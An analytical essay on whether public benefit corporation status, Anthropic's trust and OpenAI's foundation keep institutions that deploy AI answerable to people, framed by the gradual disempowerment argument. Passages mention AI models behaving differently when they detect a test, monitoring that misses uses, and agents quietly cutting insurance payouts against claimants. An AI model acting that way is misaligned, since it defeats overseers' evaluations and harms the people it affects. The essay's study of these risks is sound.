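# Governance reforms that tie institutions' use of AI to human beneficiaries

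## Why do institutions answer to people today, and what could AI change?

Companies, investment funds, foundations and public bodies decide a growing share of what AI systems do. Most of these institutions are supposed to act for particular people, either by law or by their own account. A pension fund acts for its savers, a charity for the people its founders had in mind, and a company for its shareholders and sometimes for a wider public named in its charter. Several governance reforms aim to hold institutions to these commitments when AI does the work. They include charters that commit a company to a public purpose, trusts that can appoint a company's directors, schemes that let savers direct the votes on shares they own through a fund, seats for workers on boards, mandatory reports on how AI affects people, legal duties for directors, and public ownership. Most of these reforms are older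 than modern AI, and their designers assumed that people would staff the institution and that other people could follow what it was doing.

An AI-directing institution is a company, fund, foundation or public body that decides what tasks AI systems carry out. A private user who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday sets the task, judges the result and goes on the holiday. In an institution, different people fill those roles. Suppose an insurer puts AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in charge of claims. Managers pick a target, perhaps a lower average payout, and engineers, often at another firm, turn it into instructions. The board sees a quarterly figure, while a customer with a flooded kitchen gets the decision. The target can work against her even if nobody involved wishes her harm, and she may never learn that it exists.

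A beneficiary is a person whose interest the institution exists to serve, either by law or only by the institution's own account. Customers do not always qualify. The woman with the flooded kitchen is a beneficiary if her insurer is a mutual, which its policyholders own. If outside shareholders own the insurer, they are the beneficiaries and she is a customer with a contract. Her own pension fund may be one of those shareholders, in which case the lower payouts add a few pence to her pension but deprive her of the money to repair her kitchen.

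An institution is answerable to someone when it must give that person an account of what it did, and the person can impose a consequence if the account is poor. An insurer that publishes a yearly statement on responsible AI, for example, has given an account, but it is not answerable to its readers if they can do nothing about a bad one.

### Who can impose a consequence now

Workers have the most direct hold over institutions, because an institution staffed by people can do only what those people will carry out. A claims handler whose manager tells her to reject valid claims can refuse, resign, or report the instruction to a regulator or a newspaper. One resignation has little effect on the insurer, but if many handlers leave or strike together, claims pile up and the firm has to bargain. Workers can use this power without a board seat or a clause in the charter, though laws that protect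 strikers and whistleblowers make it much safer to use.

Customers can take their money elsewhere, individually or in a boycott. That works when there is a competitor to switch to and customers can tell what they are getting. The woman knows that the insurer refused her claim, but not whether it refused most claims like hers, which she would need to know before choosing another insurer or persuading other people to leave.

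Investors can sell their shares, which pushes down the price and can make it more expensive for the company to raise money. They can also vote on some large decisions and on who sits on the board, and a majority can replace the directors. But many people own shares only through a pension or index fund, whose manager usually casts the votes.

All of this depends on legislatures and courts. Legislatures write the rules on strikes, competition, company votes and insurance, and legislators in a democracy need to win elections. Courts enforce those rules, but only when someone brings a case, and two legal ideas determine much of what courts can do.

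The first is fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandson and names her brother as trustee, the brother must invest it sensibly and may not lend it to his own struggling restaurant, even if he is sure the restaurant will recover. Company directors owe similar duties, but generally to the company itself and in most cases not to customers or the public.

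The second is standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. In the family trust, the grandson can sue his great-uncle, but the grandson's schoolteacher can't, no matter how much she cares about the money. This causes trouble when an institution promises to serve "the public", because its charter may impose a real duty that no member of the public has standing to enforce.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

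All of these people have more leverage over an institution that needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) bases its argument on that dependence. The title refers to the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human participation they once needed. In the paper's scenario, managers, officials and customers bring about this loss through ordinary decisions, each reasonable at the time, without a sudden takeover or an AI system that plots for power.

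Economies and states today broadly deliver what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this. People keep them in line partly through explicit acts such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. Their reliance on human labor and thought also constrains them implicitly, since a state or company that let its people sicken, starve or lose all goodwill would damage itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit constraint is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

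AI then weakens both the implicit support and the explicit acts. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, the implicit support disappears, because the institution no longer harms itself by neglecting people. Explicit acts also lose force. Workers gain no leverage by striking if their employer no longer needs them. Consumer choice depends on having money to spend, and most people get theirs from wages. Good intentions at one firm do not stop the process, because managers who keep human staff on principle must compete with rivals who don't.

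The outcome is worse than simple neglect for two reasons. First, institutions already face some incentives that are bad for people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than human staff did. In the insurer's case, human claims staff told to cut payouts will go along with some questionable methods but refuse others, while an AI agent might search millions of past claims for the wording least likely to provoke an appeal without objecting to anything. Second, the effects spread from one part of society to another, as when companies turn wealth into political influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end state in which humanity cannot command resources or affect outcomes, possibly permanently, and in the extreme case cannot secure its own subsistence.

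States that live on oil offer a partial precedent. A government that relies on taxes from wages and trade needs a population that works, learns and mostly complies, and people have used that need to win a say in how the state runs. A rentier state gets most of its income from a source, such as oil, that needs few of its citizens to exploit it. Its rulers can pay for the army, the police and many subsidies while asking little of the public, so they have less reason to find out what the public wants. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. It might face even fewer constraints than an oil state, which still needs human soldiers, police and clerks who can refuse an order. AI systems that did the policing and paperwork would remove that check.

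The comparison with rentier states is better evidence about power than about living standards. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Citizens there can live fairly well and still have little power over their governments, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Norway fits the theory less well, because it is a large oil producer that has stayed a democracy. It had parties, courts and a tax-paying public long before it found oil in 1969. If this sequence explains the difference, rules that people secure while the state depends on them may last after that dependence ends. *Position* similarly argues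 that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

### How well the argument stands up

A common objection is that corporations and bureaucracies escaped human control long before language models existed. Companies staffed entirely by people have poisoned rivers, and governments have pursued growth in national output while wealth became concentrated among a few. On this view, people prospered even though institutions never served them very well, and AI merely continues an old trend.

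Kulveit and colleagues reply that those institutions still had to run on human staff. They could do only what people could think of and employees were willing to carry out, and they had to keep at least those employees healthy and minimally cooperative. AI removes the need for those employees. In identifying this change, Kulveit and colleagues also concede that dependence on staff gave only partial protection. Employees have carried out terrible orders, and a company's dependence on its staff protects them better than it protects the people downstream of its factory. A reform that somehow restored the workplace of 2020 would again limit how badly institutions can behave, but beneficiaries would still need more protection than that.

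Other critics accept that human labor may lose its value but deny that people must therefore lose control. Shareholders would still own the companies that AI systems ran. Many shareholders today collect dividends without knowing what happens inside their companies, and retired people live on savings although no employer needs their work. This argument is probably the best reason to take ownership and voting reforms seriously. But it doesn't help people who own nothing, and it assumes that owners could still enforce their rights against managers and AI systems they cannot understand, in courts run by a state that no longer depends on them either.

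People also disagree about whether the danger requires faulty AI. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these paths still depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims other than the ones people intended, and considers them much less worrying than AI that seeks power outright. When institutions direct AI, it matters which people's intentions count. An agent that lowers payouts exactly as an insurer's managers asked is well aligned with the managers, but the woman with the flooded kitchen still has the same problem.

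Jedlička's more sociological complaint, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that the scenario contains only feedback that speeds the process up, and depicts a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". History suggests that people organise, often well in advance of the events they expect. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by the advocacy group TechEquity in *AI & Jobs*, 70% of Americans already expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% about a year earlier. Such alarm may not lead to rules. People usually express opposition through strikes, boycotts and votes, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes and boycotts lose force as the process advances. Jedlička's point is therefore most persuasive for the early years, while employers still need the people who object.

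### How much labor AI has replaced by late 2026

The change still appears to be in its early years, judging by the United States, which has the most detailed figures. Unemployment there was 4.0% in November 2026, so the economy still needs workers. However, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, and that the unemployment rate fell only because people left the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year. An ageing population or lower immigration could produce the same pattern without AI.

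The clearest change is among young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and lower exposure to AI. By June 2026, employment in the highly exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and there was little sign of extra dismissals. The three economists call the pattern descriptive. The gap shrinks once they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

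Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for harm to recent graduates' employment in the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise in unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. The two studies can both be right, since a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed. But they rule out the more dramatic accounts of AI's effect on graduate employment, at least for now.

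Direct counts of jobs lost to AI are small. A Goldman Sachs analysis described in Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026) puts US layoffs attributed to AI at 208,000 since May 2023, compared with about 160 million payroll jobs. In a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The survey's question about lost jobs, reported in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), does not capture jobs that employers never advertised.

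Labor's share of income gives a gloomier picture. Kulveit and colleagues described the share as stable at around 60%. By the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Most of the fall came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The decline suggests that workers' bargaining position can erode for decades while nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

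So employers still need people, and workers still have leverage over institutions. That leverage seems to be weakening first in hiring. A claims department that stops hiring faces no strike or dismissal hearings, but a few years later it has fewer people who could refuse or report an instruction.

### Four questions for any reform

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, describes a condition in which "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". Shareholders might still vote, trustees might still meet and regulators might still receive their reports, without any of this changing what the AI systems do. A reform that seems well designed can still lead to this condition, and four questions help predict whether it will.

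1. Who holds the power? The answer should be particular people. "Stakeholders" or "humanity" cannot attend a meeting or sign a court filing, so somebody acts for them, and it matters who chose that person and who can remove them.

2. Can they enforce it? They might have standing to sue, enough votes to replace the directors, or control of something the institution cannot do without. A right to express concern is weaker than any of these. So is a right that the institution can amend away, or one that costs more to use than any single holder could gain.

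3. Does it depend on human work? Some legal rights begin only when a company employs a certain number of people, and the force of a strike depends on how badly the employer needs the strikers. Both shrink as AI replaces staff. A vote attached to a share does not, although a shareholder who lives on wages may have to sell the share.

4. Can its holders understand what the AI systems do? The directors of the insurer could receive every claims decision its agents made last year, several million of them, along with a summary that another AI system wrote. They would have far more information than any board had in 2020, and they might still be unable to say whether the woman with the flooded kitchen got a fair hearing.

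## Does public benefit corporation status bind a company to the public?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Maryland passed the first American PBC law in 2010, and Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, followed in 2013. Two of the leading AI developers are now Delaware PBCs, Anthropic since 2021 and OpenAI since October 2025. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) puts the two companies' combined value in June 2026 at more than $1.8 trillion. Each company also has a separate body with powers over its board, a trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI. These bodies are additions to PBC status, which on its own works only through directors and shareholders.

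### What the statute compels and what it permits

The rules take up eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The charter must name at least one specific public benefit, defined as a positive effect, or a reduced negative effect, on some group or interest other than the shareholders. The effect can be medical, artistic, scientific, technological or almost anything else. Vital Farms, which sells eggs and butter, lists the ethical treatment of animals. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Anthropic's charter, which commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". An inspector could check Vital Farms' commitment by visiting some farms, but Anthropic's is so broad that the company could cite it to justify either releasing a powerful model or withholding it.

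Directors must then run the company in a way that balances the three interests. This departs from the rule for ordinary Delaware companies, whose directors may look after workers or customers only as a way of increasing long-term value for shareholders. PBC directors may treat the public benefit as an end in itself. But the statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so a board could consider the public benefit at every meeting, decide each time that shareholders need the money more, and probably still comply.

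The statute also protects directors from complaints about how they strike the balance. They owe no duty to people merely because those people stand to gain from the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A director meets her duties to the shareholders and the company if she was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. Many companies also have a charter clause that shields directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. If a director had no conflict, failing to balance does not count as either, unless the charter provides otherwise.

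Suppose the insurer in the flooded-kitchen case became a PBC and named fair treatment of policyholders as its public benefit. Its board could pay claims more generously than shareholders would like. The woman could still sue over her policy, but she could not sue the directors for giving no weight to fair treatment.

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement about its progress. It covers the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress toward them, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although its charter or bylaws can require both.

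To stop being a public benefit corporation, a company must amend its charter, which requires a board proposal and a shareholder vote. According to Chen and Mezzanotti, the vote needed to change status fell from 90% of outstanding shares to two-thirds in 2015 and a simple majority in 2020. That majority is now enough either to adopt the form or to leave it. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the statute still provides when shareholders can abandon the form so easily.

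So the statute requires a company to name a purpose, weigh it and report on it to its shareholders. It lets the board decide whether to give up money for that purpose.

### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold a minimum stake on the day they file. In a private company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of the outstanding shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

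| Value of the company | Stake needed if private | Stake needed if listed | Listed stake as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million | 2% |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million | 0.02% |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million | 0.0002% |

The two tests for a listed company are equivalent when it is worth $100 million, and above that the $2 million test is easier to meet. While a company worth $1 trillion is private, plaintiffs need $20 billion of its stock. At most 50 separate holders could qualify on their own, and in practice they would be founders, big venture funds and corporate partners. Once the company lists, the requirement falls by a factor of 10,000, to $2 million. A mid-sized pension fund could meet it, as could an early employee with a good stock grant, or 2,000 small investors who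 each hold $1,000 of shares and sue together.

All of these people are still shareholders. If the charter names humanity as the beneficiary, that includes a person in Manila or Lagos, but she has no standing to sue. She can buy shares and join a suit, but only as an investor, and the directors would still owe her no duty as a member of humanity. Most investors with $2 million at stake also have little reason to sue for the public's sake, since they would be paying lawyers to make the company do something that might lower the value of their own shares.

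A campaign group or charitable foundation might be an exception. It could buy and hold $2 million of stock in a listed AI company, which would give it the right to sue over how the directors balance competing interests. It would have to buy the stock before the decision it wanted to challenge, because a plaintiff suing on the company's behalf generally must have owned shares when the directors made that decision. This right is probably the most useful result of listing for the public, though it depends on someone with money volunteering to act on the public's behalf.

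### The first court decision

Nearly thirteen years passed before a Delaware court ruled on what PBC directors owe. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Early in 2025 it was about to breach an agreement with its lenders that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two of those lenders, which already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered $20 million if they could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round, and their holding would rise to nearly 85%.

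Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a shareholder vote. The board never held one, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal. Holders of nearly 30% then sued, so they met the 2% rule.

Cook (2026), the judge in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, dismissed the shareholders' case. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders, but Cook held that PBC directors have no such single aim, because the statute tells them to balance three interests. He dismissed the case under the provision that protects informed and disinterested directors. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and their complaint that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal concerned only their own financial interest. Cook reasoned that a plaintiff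 must allege failures on all three interests to show that PBC directors were not properly informed.

The duty to consider more people therefore made these directors harder to sue. Students, whom MPower existed to help, took no part in the case, and the complaint did not address whether the deal was good for them.

A better-prepared suit might get further. The shareholders argued only late in the case that the board had done no balancing, offered no facts to support the claim, and had not used their right to inspect the company's records. Cook also left open whether courts should review a sale of control more strictly and ask if the board's balance was reasonable. Still, lawyers for companies found the ruling reassuring. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect significant protection for boards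 that act on an informed basis, without conflicts and for a rational purpose. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise directors to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. That advice might make directors think about the public more often, but it also shows that a careful board may need little evidence of balancing.

### How companies use the form

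Debate over public benefit corporations (PBCs) has usually been about whether their commitment to the public is sincere. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) describes admirers who saw PBCs as a framework for reformed capitalism and critics who saw them as a disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. Researchers have since learned a good deal about who funds these companies and what their charters contain, but much less about how they treat the public.

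Chen and Mezzanotti studied all 5,588 public benefit corporations (PBCs) registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. Among start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups. The gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points when they excluded companies that converted later and compared firms founded in the same year. Adjusting for industry and state barely changed it. The average PBC deal raised $20.3 million, compared with $18.8 million for other companies. Investors' PBC deals led to stock market listings at least as often as their other deals.

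They also found 943 companies that became PBCs after they were founded. Of these, 372 also raised venture capital, and nearly 80% of those converted in or after the quarter of their first venture investment. Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so they evidently did not mind it. Either they shared the company's purpose or they had concluded that the form would do them little harm.

There is decent evidence that some investors care about the purpose. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after they raised a fund with social aims. When states restricted public pension funds from considering such aims, the share of start-ups there that chose to be PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of only 1.4%. But investors' preference for the label is little evidence of how PBCs behave. Chen and Mezzanotti themselves point out that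 nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary company.

Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined whether listed PBCs bind themselves more tightly than the statute requires. He compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions, with 340 charters of similar ordinary companies. Only four of the 19 required a supermajority vote to drop PBC status. Thirteen of the other fifteen used a supermajority requirement to protect other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write one. No charter made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.

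Nine of the 19 companies had classes of shares with unequal votes, which usually keep founders in control and can protect a purpose from impatient investors for as long as the founders believe in it. Twelve were certified, either directly or through a subsidiary, by B Lab, a non-profit that assesses companies' social and environmental record. Certification describes past behavior and doesn't bind a company afterward. Dammann counts these devices generously and finds that 16 of the 19 used at least one. He also finds stronger charters where the law firm had worked on such a listing before, and concludes that legislators should wait while practice matures. His finding on law firms is encouraging, but these lawyers write the charter for the company, and inexperience doesn't seem to explain why no charter included a provision that makes lawsuits easier.

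Delaware PBCs can send their biennial statements to shareholders alone, so it is hard to learn how many write them. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties came in the MPower case, which the shareholders lost before they could gather evidence from the defendants.

### Entering the form and leaving it

Companies can adopt the form at any stage. The software maker Veeva Systems listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. The online course provider Coursera also converted in 2021.

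Elon Musk's AI company xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI. CNBC discovered the change in state records, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes it. The company had begun in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with the stated purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year and xAI to publish a report. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's rule.

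OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have missed xAI's exit from PBC status. When he defended OpenAI's plan to become a PBC in May 2025, he named xAI as another AI lab that used the structure. A commitment that a company can end without its closest competitors noticing gives the public little security. Listed companies cannot leave as quietly because they must hold a public shareholder vote, but a founder with most of the votes can still win it.

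### The case for letting a board refuse money

Defenders of the form can accept nearly all of this and still think it worthwhile, because it lets well-meaning directors turn down money. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a report for the Associated Press, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Musk had offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so Gadinis argues that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing to sell, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the likely effect on public debate against the price.

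The example somewhat overstates how tightly the law binds ordinary boards. Directors must get the best price only once they have decided to sell control. Before that, they have broad latitude to reject a bid if they can connect the refusal to shareholders' long-term interests. Twitter's board might have argued that advertisers would leave under Musk. PBC status helps most when no such argument is available, or when the board has decided to sell and prefers a trusted buyer who offers less. In those cases, the directors can give their real reason without inviting a lawsuit they would probably lose.

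The directors might still lose their seats, because shareholders who wanted to accept Musk's offer could elect new directors at the next opportunity unless the founders controlled enough votes to stop them. The same protection also covers a board that chooses to sell. MPower's directors used it to defend selling control at a low price over the objections of most shareholders, and they did not need to show that students would benefit.

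The form can also support a board that holds back a product. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, a column on Anthropic's planned stock market listing, cites a letter in which the founders say that withholding their most capable model until they had suitable safeguards cost the company substantial revenue. But Gadinis also notes that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks and drugmakers, which pay for predictability. An ordinary company with those customers could have made the same decision and defended it as good for shareholders. The form would matter more if the restraint never benefited shareholders, which is also when a board would face the most pressure to abandon it. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking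 investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit

The strongest objection to the public benefit corporation is that it lets the board define the public's interest without asking the public. Directors set the objectives, choose how to measure them and assess the results. This is a risk even if directors act in good faith. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and never ask how they should measure that. If a board defined the benefit as building advanced AI quickly, it could sincerely report success every two years while the people affected disagreed.

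Lévesque goes further, comparing Alphabet, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic and concluding that all three end up resolving conflicts in favor of financial interest. This is too sweeping, because Anthropic clashed with the US government to keep its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Three companies that all need vast amounts of capital are also a poor test of what a legal form can do. But her comparison does put the burden of proof on the form's defenders, who would need to show decisions that a PBC made and an ordinary company in the same position would not have made. The examples so far have other plausible explanations.

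A company could bind itself more tightly, largely through its charter. It could name a benefit that outsiders can measure, publish its statements, hire an independent assessor and require a two-thirds vote to give up public benefit status. It could also make a failure to balance interests count as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which the statute expressly allows. For example, an insurer might commit to paying a certain share of valid claims within thirty days. A shareholder could then compare the insurer's record with its promise, but policyholders would still depend on a shareholder to do so.

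None of this depends on how many people the company employs, so public benefit corporation status would survive automation better than a right to strike would. But the requirement that directors be informed might not survive as well. Delaware directors must inform themselves of the important information reasonably available to them, and AI could reduce what is available. Gadinis lists several warnings from Anthropic's prospectus: the company's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring misses some uses, and it may lose sight of its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code. At the insurer, directors could read an AI-written summary of last year's claims, record in the minutes that they had considered policyholders, and qualify for the statute's protection. If a shareholder with $2 million of stock suspected that the claims agents were cheating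 people, she could ask to inspect the company's records, but they might contain only the same summary.

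## Can a trust or foundation hold a company to its purpose?

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public ahead of profit, but they are elected by shareholders, who usually prefer profit. Some founders therefore create a trust or foundation, write a purpose into its governing document, and give it shares with votes to elect directors. In the purest version, the shares carry no right to profits, so the people voting them gain nothing when the company earns more.

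A trust for the fair treatment of policyholders might hold one special share in the insurer, with the right to elect most of the board. The woman with the flooded kitchen would still have no vote and no claim against the directors. But if the claims agents were cheating people like her, the trustees could replace the directors who allowed it, without going to court or persuading any investors. Whether they would depends on what they find out and who can stop them.

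### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named people, and its purpose matches the one in the company's charter. The trust owns the only share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before its stock market listing, this share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no vote on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. The majority is four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

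The trust has room for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect each other. Anthropic's board appointed the first five. Four trustees were in office in late October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

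The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can take jobs there. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management.

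In a family trust, a beneficiary can sue a careless trustee. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the person who creates it must name somebody else who can enforce it, or a court will. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites Anthropic's legal advisers as saying that its trust can be enforced by the company itself and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They are an odd choice to protect the public, because shareholders have good reason to sue trustees who damage the company but very little reason to sue trustees who let it take profitable risks.

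The trustees also share power with Anthropic's seven co-founders. For its listing on November 19, 2026, Anthropic created a single Class F share, which the founders hold through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trustees don't choose. Public investors get one vote per share, but their combined votes can never exceed 49.9%. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, judging by the share counts in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Founder control of this kind is fairly common. Of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock.

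If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among public investors. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trustees' share has no end date, so their relative power should grow as founders leave. Investors would gain less from the founders' departure than they might expect. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes a plan to divide the board at that point into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors in any year.

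It is harder to establish who could take away the trustees' power. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the charter in force just before the listing, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' agreement and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) infers that any way to bypass the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold a fifth class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain matters.

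There is a decent case for such an override, because five trustees who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt, and nobody could otherwise remove them. But the founders and many employees also own ordinary stock, so they would gain financially from overruling trustees who were holding back a lucrative product.

The founders and trustees do restrain each other on Anthropic's public benefit status. Either group could stop the company from giving it up, the trustees through their directors and the founders through their shareholder votes.

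### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. It needed more money than donors would give, so it created for-profit subsidiaries, sold investors stakes in them, and left the charity's board in charge of everything. Investors agreed to cap their returns at up to 100 times their investment. The cap was generous, since Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, would have reached it only after earning $1.3 trillion. But the directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and investors could not vote them out.

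On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Large numbers of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but if they had held firm, they might have kept control of a charity whose researchers all worked for Microsoft. Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on AI start-ups, trace the friction to OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a business in the name of safety. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence that profit defeated safety at OpenAI, but much better evidence that a board with full formal control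 can be forced to reverse a decision within a week.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the plan, the commercial business would become a public benefit corporation, and the charity would exchange its control for shares and spend the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract investment. Critics, including the signatories of a legal letter titled "Not For Private Gain", organised against it.

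Their opposition seems to have mattered, because the recapitalisation of October 2025 was quite different from the earlier proposals. The business still became a public benefit corporation, but the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. It also holds 26% of the shares. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers this stronger protection than the earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants.

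The foundation has much of this because of two state attorneys general. Donors and users generally can't sue a Delaware charity for neglecting its purpose, but the state's attorney general can, on behalf of the public. OpenAI is a Delaware charity based in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object, and they set conditions. A memorandum with California confirms the foundation's appointment rights. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the terms bar the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests at all, which is stricter than the balancing Delaware law requires of other public benefit corporations.

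Voters in both states elect their attorneys general, which gives some members of the public indirect influence over OpenAI. Nobody outside Anthropic and its shareholders appears to have similar influence over Anthropic's trustees. This influence can be strong enough to block a sale. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it, and residents of the town of Hershey feared losing jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court and stopped the sale. But elected officials may protect their own voters at the expense of everyone else, and OpenAI's mission is meant to cover all of humanity.

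The attorneys general also had the most leverage before the deal closed, when OpenAI needed something from them. Now they would have to find a breach and bring a case against a very rich opponent. Aprill warns that outsiders will struggle to judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little.

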